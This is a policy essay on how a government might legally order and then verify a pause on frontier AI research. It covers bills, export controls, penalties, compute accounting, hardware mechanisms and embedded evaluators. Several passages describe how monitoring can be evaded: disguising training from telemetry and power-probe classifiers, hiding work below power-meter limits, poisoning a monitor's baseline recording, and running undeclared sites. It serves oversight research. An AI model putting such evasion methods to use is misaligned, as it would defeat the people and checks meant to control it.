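A law that named only the half-dozen leading developers would leave any newcomer free to continue. Legislators have so far preferred thresholds based on revenue or computing. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, applied only to developers with gross revenue above $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Those above $500 million would also have had to publish a safety framework, ArcaMax reported. A 2025 Senate bill would instead cover any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

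Neither test is enough for a pause on research. In 2025, Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised $2 billion before it had anything to sell. A revenue test would have missed it. Other tests have gaps too:

| Test | Who could escape it |
|---|---|
| Revenue | A well-funded start-up with no customers |
| Size of the largest training run | A company that runs research agents on somebody else's model |
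| Chips owned or rented | A company that spreads its chips over many subsidiaries |
| Research spending | A company that records research as product development |

A safer rule would cover any company that meets at least one of the four criteria. It would also cover some businesses that do little AI research, but they would have little work to stop.

The order would also have to count related companies together. Otherwise, if the limit were 10,000 chips, a developer with 60,000 could stay under it by dividing them among seven subsidiaries. A draft federal statute by the policy analyst Dean Ball defines an affiliate by direct or indirect control, which would cover subsidiaries but not suppliers. Amazon, for example, is a major investor in Anthropic and provides much of its computing power, but does not control it. The order should therefore forbid anyone from doing restricted work for a covered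 company, or from knowingly selling it computing power for that work. The same rule would cover contractors that write training tasks.

### Start date and records

The order should take effect when a company receives it. Federal rulemaking usually gives the public weeks or months to comment, and a developer could use that time to stockpile training data or rush through a large run.

Once it received the order, the company would have to keep its job logs, code changes, checkpoints and internal messages, including those it normally deletes on a schedule. It should also send the regulator a hash of every current checkpoint, so auditors can later tell which models existed when the pause began. During the June suspension, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies that used Claude to keep records of when they cut off access and which model they used instead. It also told them to check whether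 a vendor was still sending requests to a suspended model. A developer under a research order would need similar records for its internal jobs.

### Penalties that outweigh the gain

The 2025 Senate bill sets a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation. Anthropic took in about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so at the minimum rate it could treat the fine as a small business expense. For a company that thinks only about money, a fine works if:

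fine × chance of getting caught > gain from continuing

If six months of secret research were worth $10 billion to a company with a 25% chance of getting caught, a fine would have to exceed $40 billion to deter it. That is more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its first-half rate, and a court might never collect that much.

The order would therefore have to rely mainly on other penalties. A regulator could make the company delete any model it trained in violation of the order, which would remove much of the gain, although researchers would still know what they had learned. The Federal Trade Commission set a small precedent in 2021, when it made the photo app Everalbum delete algorithms it had developed with users' photos. Prison sentences for executives who knowingly break the order would be harder to treat as a business expense, and export control law already allows sentences of up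 to 20 years. The AI Futures Project thinks that with harsh enough penalties, protecting and interviewing whistleblowers might be enough to verify how companies divide their compute.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, another company told the Trump administration that it could get past Mythos 5's safeguards. Officials failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release of its newest models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On June 12, three days after the launch, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter placing Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls.

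The letter barred all foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic employees, from the two models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user from both. Its other models stayed available.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow bypass that had exposed a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) recounts that David Sacks, by then a former White House official, said the bypass had made a cyber weapon operable.

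On June 26, Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The State of AI put the group at more than 100 companies and institutions, and noted that Anthropic's non-citizen employees also regained access. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, but only to a short list of approved customers, at the government's request. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) called the result an "ad hoc regulatory environment". Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks, according to DW. Customers regained access to both Anthropic models on July 1.

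The order was very effective at stopping a release. A single letter, sent without a hearing or a new law, took a product away from hundreds of millions of people within hours. Anthropic obeyed even though it thought the decision was wrong. That night, *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) suggested that the pause AI safety experts had long called for might have happened.

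The order restricted who could use two named models, Fable and Mythos, but it did not stop research. Anthropic could still train their successors, and citizens and permanent residents on its staff could lawfully keep using both models in their experiments. Rozenshtein warned that a control on the models' weights might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

### Could existing powers stop research?

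Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a license for certain exports. Just Security reports that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chip technology to China, but Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described their use against a model as unprecedented.

It is doubtful that using a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user never sees the weights or the source code, and that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government could reply that foreign rivals can copy a model's abilities through distillation. But the rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can, with effort, work out the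 source code from it. A company sued over the order on June 23, and the controls ended a week later, before the courts could settle the question.

Export law applies much more clearly to the weights themselves. Inside a company, though, an export control on weights would restrict only employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. A research pause based on export law would therefore keep some researchers from working without stopping the experiments.

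Emergency economic powers are a worse fit. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions involving foreign interests after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. An American company's experiments on its own chips are mostly a domestic matter, although the president could cite the risk of Chinese theft. The act also exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

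The Defense Production Act of 1950 at least applies to purely domestic business. Its best-known power lets the president make companies fill government orders first. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities to promote national defense, and a bold administration might try to allocate research chips to other uses. In October 1942, officials used a wartime law in a similar way, closing nonessential gold mines so that the miners would go to work in copper mines. But Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to get the military more of what it needs, which would make an order that left chips idle hard to justify. Courts do enforce such limits. In 1952, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because no law authorized it. The act's penalties are also light, at most $10,000 and a year in prison for a willful violation.

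The act is more useful for finding out what companies are doing. President Biden used it in 2023 to require developers to report very large training runs. President Trump revoked that requirement in January 2025.

A full pause might need little practical preparation, but the legal authority for it would almost certainly have to come from Congress.

### Three bills in Congress

Anthropic has said it wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent legal process. In October 2026, it confirmed it was circulating a draft bill. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reported that a judge could prohibit a model's release or use only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines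 its 'safety first' approach*, said the bill would arguably make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. The bill would be almost useless for a research pause, because a model that speeds up AI research does not imminently threaten anyone. The power over training that Amodei has since supported would go much further.

By early December, Congress had three stronger proposals. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). They differ in how much of a company's internal activity they would regulate.

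| Bill | Could the regulator halt training? | Could it halt internal use? | How soon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Yes in the July version | Probably, under the same power | Probably once the new regulator is working |
| MONITOR Act | Not through its licenses, which cover release | Not through its licenses | Probably once the new regulator is working |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes, through limits on research inputs or capability growth | Yes | Emergency orders almost immediately, most other powers after 18 months |

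As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's "development or deployment", according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. If the final version drops "development", the regulator would have no clear way to stop a training run. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but a developer could use that model to build the next one while waiting for approval.

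The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that deals directly with AI-driven research. Government evaluators inside each company would test models before any internal or external use. CAISI could limit how fast capabilities grow or how much a developer puts into research, and could require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

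Most of this would come too late. If the bill became law in March 2027, the research limits would start in September 2028, while Lifland and colleagues expect AI to match the best human researchers in 2027. Only the emergency orders would be available in time. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes them as a targeted power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". An official could probably use that power against one misbehaving research agent, but hardly against a whole industry's experiments. Congress could avoid the delay by writing a temporary research cap into the law and letting CAISI replace it later.

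A separate proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their most advanced models. The Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action against systems capable of catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Representative Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Like the SAFE AI Act's emergency orders, this power is for stopping a dangerous system, not for pacing research.

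### Powers under the EU AI Act

The European Commission already has some of the authority these bills would create. Since August 2026, it has been able to require the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU or have the provider withdraw it. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% would be a little under $1 billion if revenue for the full year matched its first-half rate.

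But the act generally does not apply to research and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission could keep an American model out of Europe, and the lost sales might persuade its developer to cooperate, but the Commission could not order the developer to stop a training run in Texas.

### Antitrust law and voluntary pauses

Companies could also agree among themselves to stop, but US antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to hold back better products looks like one. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. Good motives are a weak defense. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that public safety justified its ban on competitive bidding.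 Customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

*Coordinated Pausing*, published in 2023 by the Centre for the Governance of AI, named antitrust as one of the main obstacles to its scheme. In the four versions it described, developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to pause, share an auditor whose findings would trigger a pause for all of them, or be required by law to pause. The agreement and the shared auditor carry the most antitrust risk, because both involve competitors promising each other to pause.

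Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Public statements are weak evidence of an agreement, and the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust liability since 1961. Still, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

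A binding order removes most of the antitrust risk, because each company is obeying the government and doesn't need a deal with its rivals. An informal request from officials gives much less protection. In 1940, the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies had illegally fixed prices, and that tacit approval from government employees would not have excused them.

The White House's current accord with frontier companies is voluntary. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes it as nonbinding, although the participants set official deadlines on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Hiring auditors should raise few antitrust problems, but a joint promise to stop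 training would raise serious ones, even if the companies made it at the White House.

Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies for national defense. Officials supervise the meetings, and companies that follow the agreement have a defense against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency set one up in 2020 for medical supplies during the pandemic. A similar agreement could cover a short research pause while Congress worked on a law, but any company could refuse to join.

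### A court-ordered halt

Some campaigners are going to court rather than waiting for Congress. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, Claims Journal reported. They want the court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite the companies' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

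Judges can forbid unfair practices under these laws, but private plaintiffs generally have to show that they have already lost money or property because of the practice, which is difficult when the main harm is still to come. If the nonprofits won, a judge with no technical staff would have to define "further development" and supervise research at five companies, while developers outside the case could continue their work.

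## Checking compliance through computing records and hardware

A regulator or judge who ordered companies to stop AI-driven research would need a way to find out whether they had stopped. The main method is compute accounting, which works much like a financial audit. A company's chips supply a fixed number of chip-hours each day, and the company has to explain where all of them went. An authority would check the explanation in five steps:

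1. Count the company's AI chips and record where they are.
2. Have the company declare what each cluster does.
3. Compare the declarations with power use, network traffic and the logs of the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips.
4. Re-run a sample of the declared work.
5. Look for sites that the company did not declare.

An authority could start counting chips and collecting declarations immediately. The technical checks are less mature, and researchers have tested several of them only on a single chip.

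### Counting the chips

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues would require each country to keep a register of its clusters, listing the type, number, location and serial numbers of the chips and how they are connected. Countries would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips, so that inspectors could watch the move. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction, because someone might otherwise repair them and use them in secret.

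Under the treaty, owners would still own their chips, but clusters of fewer than about 1,000 chips would move to monitored facilities, where the owners could use them remotely. Large data centers could stay where they are. Having fewer sites would reduce the number of inspectors needed and make it easier for governments to disable the chips if a country broke the rules.

A national authority could compare a company's register with the sales records of the few firms that make AI chips. For rented chips, it could use cloud providers' billing records. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 ways of monitoring and controlling chips and considers cloud records usable today because providers already log chip-hours, chip types and power draw. But each provider has records only of its own customers, so the authority would have to combine them. Cloud records also would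 not cover chips that a developer runs in its own buildings.

### Checking the totals

The company's declaration would list every job, with the model, the number of chips, the hours, and the person or agent that started it. Suppose the company has a cluster of 10,000 chips, which supplies 240,000 chip-hours a day, and reports 200,000 for customers, 20,000 for misuse classifiers, and 8,000 for idle or broken chips. The remaining 12,000 chip-hours are what 500 chips would supply running around the clock. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and runs at 40% utilization, those 500 chips would supply about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP a day, enough for a daily training run above the draft treaty's reporting threshold.

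A dishonest company would make its totals match the scheduler logs used to check them, since it controls those logs. The authority therefore needs measurements that the company cannot alter, such as the electricity entering the building and the data leaving it.

Total electricity use is weak evidence of how much computation took place. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values in the calculation and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls, so a small amount of computation can use as much power as a large amount. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this variation on Nvidia A100 chips and calculated how much undeclared work could go undetected even with a perfect power meter. Their upper limit was 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in its declared number format. (It can exceed 1 because hidden work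 may use a faster format.) That limit assumes the conditions most favorable to the cheater, but they also found a schedule that would hide at least 0.41 times that capacity.

With the strictest additional controls, including re-running the declared work under observation, the limit falls to 5.9%, which is still slightly more than the 5% of compute that the AI Futures Project's 70/25/5 rule leaves for unrestricted research.

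Network traffic could provide better evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit on the cables between a data center and the outside world and compute a hash of all the data that passes. The authority would keep the hashes and could later choose one and require the company, which keeps the data, to submit the matching data to a secure facility. The facility would check the data without showing it to inspectors. If 0.1% of the records are false, a random sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one false record, regardless of the total number of records. The device is still a design, but its designers expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

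The device is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving the building. It works better for stolen or secretly trained models, because they are huge files, than for research, where the useful result of an experiment may be a single number that an employee can remember.

### Why training is easier to recognize than research

A frontier training run stands out for its size and because its chips exchange far more data than they would when serving customers. At each training step, the chips run the model forward, work backward to calculate how to adjust its weights, and then update them, while serving customers requires only the forward pass.

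Experiments often involve training too, but an experiment may need only a few dozen chips for an afternoon. It can look just like a customer fine-tuning a model or a product team improving a misuse filter. If a pause allows any small training jobs, the authority has to find out what each one is for, and it can't learn that by measuring the chips.

Research agents are harder still to recognize, because their work involves the same kind of computation as serving customers. To distinguish an agent improving a training method from one repairing a customer's website, the authority has to know who sent the request and what happened to the answer. Matching requests to customers' accounts might be enough under the 100% rule, but the authority would have to examine the requests themselves if the rule permitted some internal use.

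Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference less clear, because the chips spend much of a training run doing inference while the model generates attempts at a task.

Scher and colleagues thought it would be much easier to verify that nobody was training a new model than to verify that existing models were not doing dangerous work. Checking existing models matters more now that they speed up AI research.

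### Classifying workloads

Chips already have sensors for power, temperature, memory use and other conditions. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read these sensors once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. They then disguised training in 20 ways and tested the classifier each time on a disguise it had not encountered. It detected at least 90% of the training under 15 of the disguises, but its accuracy on the hardest cases was only 43% to 87%. An operator could also falsify the readings unless the chips had tamper-proof sensors.

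An external power probe can help identify what a chip is being used for. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped one to the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power caused by the weight update.

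The classifier detected three of four disguises at least 99% of the time without having been trained on them, but the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect the power dip raised the fourth's detection rate to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a cheater would need more chips or more time.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that learns the electrical pattern of a company's declared work and flags anything that looks different, so inspectors don't have to predict how the company might cheat. On one H200 GPU running a small model, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows containing training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

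The monitor depends on an honest recording of the declared work. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the monitor can learn to accept training and give no warning. In one test, adding 18 windows of training to 340 windows of honest work reduced detection of one hidden run to zero. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording closely.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle at full scale. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, which is very good for a single chip. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour. One alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, but even a rate 100 times lower would give inspectors more than 100 alarms an hour to check. An authority could choose to respond only when hundreds of connected chips raised alarms together. This would detect a large training run but miss most small experiments.

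These results are compatible with power metering giving only weak limits on how much computation a chip has done. Total energy reveals little about the amount of computation, but rapid changes in current can reveal what kind it is. However, none of the three studies tested whether research agents can be distinguished from customers' coding agents.

### Re-running declared inference

A company could declare that a cluster was answering customers when it was doing something else. To check, the authority would sample the declared requests and answers and use its own copy of the model to confirm that the answers are genuine.

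Rounding makes this harder. Chips add up long lists of numbers in an order that depends partly on how many requests they are handling, and the rounding differs slightly with the order. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 identical requests to one model produced 80 different answers, although the model was set to choose the most likely token every time.

One method for checking which model a company ran tolerates some differences between the company's output and the checker's. Both use the same random seed, a number that fixes the random choices a model makes when it writes. More than 98% of the tokens then match, and the checker measures how far off the others are. With 300 tokens, the method could distinguish the declared model almost perfectly from a copy compressed to 4-bit numbers. Checking an answer also takes less computing time than writing it,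 because a chip can process finished text three to five times as fast as it can generate it.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) showed that exact matches are also possible. The company has to record the chip type, the software versions, the number format, how it divided the model among chips, and how many requests the chips handled together. Only the last of these changes often, and recording it adds one number per step. The checker can then reproduce the calculation to the last bit, so the company cannot blame a difference on rounding. Some software for compressed models adds numbers in an unpredictable order, so a rule would have to forbid that software or accept approximate matches.

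If a re-run perfectly matches the declared work, it proves that the work took place but not that the chips did nothing else. To check for undeclared work, the authority would still have to compare the declared work with the total chip-hours. A re-run also can't distinguish a research agent's answers from a customer's, because it would confirm both. To find out what an agent was working on, someone would have to read its requests, which would expose company secrets and sometimes customers' data.

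### What hardware could do

With suitable hardware, an authority could rely less on inspectors. The possible mechanisms are at very different stages:

| Mechanism | Usable now | Early stage | Needs new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Site inspections | Signals from existing chips after a firmware update | Checks that can withstand a hostile government |
| Signed usage records | Billing records and ordinary chip counters, without protection against an operator | Outside probes and network taps | Tamper-proof counters that sign their readings |
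| Limits on links | Slower cables and switches under inspectors' control | Monitoring of the limits at full scale | Limits built into the chips |
| Licensed work only | Software controls that the owner can remove | Designs for licensing circuits | Chips that stop without a valid license |

A trusted server can check a chip's location remotely by sending it a challenge that only that chip can answer. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is less than 1,500 kilometers from the server. Scher and colleagues think firmware updates could add location tracking to modern chips, though a determined government could probably defeat it.

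*Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes location verification as a key proposal for enforcing export controls. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was considering in November 2026 as part of the annual defense bill, would require it for exported AI chips. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

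The March version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and would let it choose periodic inspections instead of signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that owners could move chips before an expected inspection. The bill covers only chips abroad, so a pause on American companies would need a separate rule.

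Limiting the connections between groups of chips would not require new chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. A group could serve customers but could not easily join a large training run. If each chip had a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and ran at 40% utilization, a group would take more than seven months to reach the draft treaty's main limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. But it would reach 10²² FLOP in a little over two days, so this method would not stop small experiments.

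With signed usage records, each chip would report how much computation it had done and add a digital signature to prevent forgery. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for this, but Ansari notes that they were meant for debugging and are poorly protected against tampering by the chip's owner. A licensing device would go further and stop the chip when its computing allowance ran out. One design would spread 10,000 security circuits across a chip, using less than 1% of its area.

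Al Ramiah and colleagues combine several such mechanisms in a "Compute Pause Button", a proposed global system for stopping training runs above a set size. A chip would halt when it reached a FLOP cap or lacked a valid license. Chips could work together only within fixed groups, and "model locking" would restrict model deployment. Chip registries, identity checks on buyers, export controls and limits on chip production would support these hardware controls. The paper compares caps and licenses to payroll taxes that employers withhold in advance, and later inspections to tax audits.

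The hardware is not ready, as the paper acknowledges. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Scher and colleagues think that once the technology worked, owners could retrofit existing chips in one to two years if governments were already tracking them. A pause in 2027 would therefore have to rely on inspectors, outside sensors and company records. Under the draft treaty, owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

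Even fully developed hardware controls would be better at limiting the amount of computation than at restricting what it is used for. A license to use a chip for serving customers would not by itself prevent a research agent from using the same chip.

### Looking for undeclared sites

These checks apply only to data centers that the authority knows about. Scher and colleagues expect sites with more than 10,000 H100s to be fairly easy to find because satellites can detect their buildings, power equipment and heat. They are unsure about sites with around 1,000 chips and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Investigators would check sales records, smuggling networks and places with unusually high power use. They might also visit aluminum smelters to make sure nobody had converted them into data centers. Interviews and whistleblowers would matter most for the smaller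 sites.

Despite the draft treaty's 120-day deadline, its appendix expects the smallest covered clusters to take up to two years to find:

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

These times assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilization. All but the very largest clusters would be registered at about the time they could finish a forbidden run, which leaves almost no margin for late discovery.

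Suppose a company hides 2,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (about the speed of an H100 with 16-bit numbers), and averages 40% use for 90 days:

2,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is six times the draft treaty's main limit, which the site would pass after about 15 days, and twice the estimated computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. But the site would need almost four years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the 2025 Senate bill.

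In 90 days, the same site could run about 620 experiments of 10²² FLOP each, or 6,200 a tenth of that size. Each of the larger experiments would be enough to train a model with 9 billion parameters on about 185 billion tokens. The site could instead run research agents. If generating text used only 4% of the chips' maximum speed, a model with 100 billion active parameters would produce 400,000 tokens a second, enough for 8,000 agents writing 50 tokens a second each. A hidden site too small to break a high training limit could therefore still undermine a research pause.

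At 2025 prices, 2,000 H100s would cost about $62 million, or 0.7% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. The chips alone would draw about 1.4 megawatts, compared with 7 megawatts for 10,000 chips. Satellites and power records might miss a site with only 2,000 chips, so sales records would probably be more useful for finding it.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is the time from the start of a violation to a dangerous result. The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal used the same idea when they set limits meant to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Other countries would then have time to notice a violation and respond. An AI pause needs a similar margin:

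time to detect + time to respond < breakout time

Suppose a dangerous model takes 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the hidden site needs 90 days. If the authority takes 30 days to confirm a suspicion, get a court order and reach the chips, it has to notice the violation within the first 60 days. A register that countries update every 90 days would be too slow on its own. If better algorithms cut the computation to a third, the run would take only 30 days, leaving the authority no time to detect it.

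A company that openly defied the order could use 100,000 of its declared chips to finish the same run in less than two days. An alarm like Kimpson's might go off within seconds, but it would achieve little if shutting down the chips took weeks. The draft treaty suggests keeping monitored sites within 12 hours of an international airport and allows for chips that the governing council could disable remotely. A national authority could station staff at the largest sites with the power to cut off a cluster immediately.

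Secret research may not involve a single large training run that inspectors could detect. Discoveries saved up during the pause would also shorten a later training run, leaving less time to respond. The authority would therefore have to look for research throughout the pause, even when no large run was under way.

A government could base its limits on how long it needs to detect and stop a violation. If it needed six months, it could restrict chips and existing models tightly enough that it expected a violator to take longer than that to build a dangerous model. But nobody knows how much more research and computation it would take to turn today's best models into dangerous ones, so the estimate would need a wide margin. More capable models would also help a violator do the research faster, so the margin would have to grow if the government delayed the pause.

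## Inspectors and whistleblowers inside the companies

Computing records can show that 200 chips ran a training job for an afternoon, but usually not why. The people who planned the job know whether they were repairing a misuse filter or trying out a method for the next model. To find out, a regulator would need inspectors inside the companies, employees willing to report violations, or preferably both.

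### What people inside can notice

| How a company might evade a pause | Why computing records could miss it | What an insider could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Describing an experiment as product work | The calculations look the same | The plan for the experiment mentions a future model |
| Relabeling capabilities work as safety research | The company writes the labels | A project changed its name when the pause began but kept its staff and goals |
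| Giving instructions aloud | Nobody writes them down | Colleagues start work that no document asked for |
| Moving research to a contractor | It runs on somebody else's chips | Invoices rise, and outside results turn up in research meetings |

Outside reviewers already learn more by reading a company's private documents. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less sure in private than in public that AI had not yet doubled its research speed. In the private version of its August report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. It considered that figure more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR knew this only because Anthropic let it read both versions. During a pause, an inspector could compare what a company tells the regulator with what its staff tell each other.

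Testing finished models is a poor substitute for having inspectors inside the company, partly because forbidden research might never produce a finished model to test. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, because those problems arose much earlier in development.

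### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to Anthropic, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI that month.

Anthropic started with METR. Six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

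In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

| Evaluator | What it may examine | Limits on what it publishes | What it would lack in a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, documents and data | Narrow redactions, no veto | A legal right to stay, or to see records the company withholds |
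| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | Redactions, and conditions on using what employees say | Free contact with employees |
| METR at OpenAI | The company's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Redactions and delays | A view of smaller experiments |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and their records | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models | Freedom to report on the models most useful for secret research |
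| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers | A duty to report to a regulator |

OpenAI's terms are stricter. Apollo has six people there for four months. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

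Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain its limits as essential.

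Transluce's six-week pilot with OpenAI starts in early December. OpenAI approves the pilot's staff and decides on requests for more access, although Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings, including those on internal-only models. A pause would require a government body to get them too.

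METR took no payment from Anthropic for assessing its research speed, and Transluce took none from the company it examined in its pilot, though both used free computing. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but it doesn't give an evaluator any power over its host. METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny, a small team for a company of Anthropic's size.

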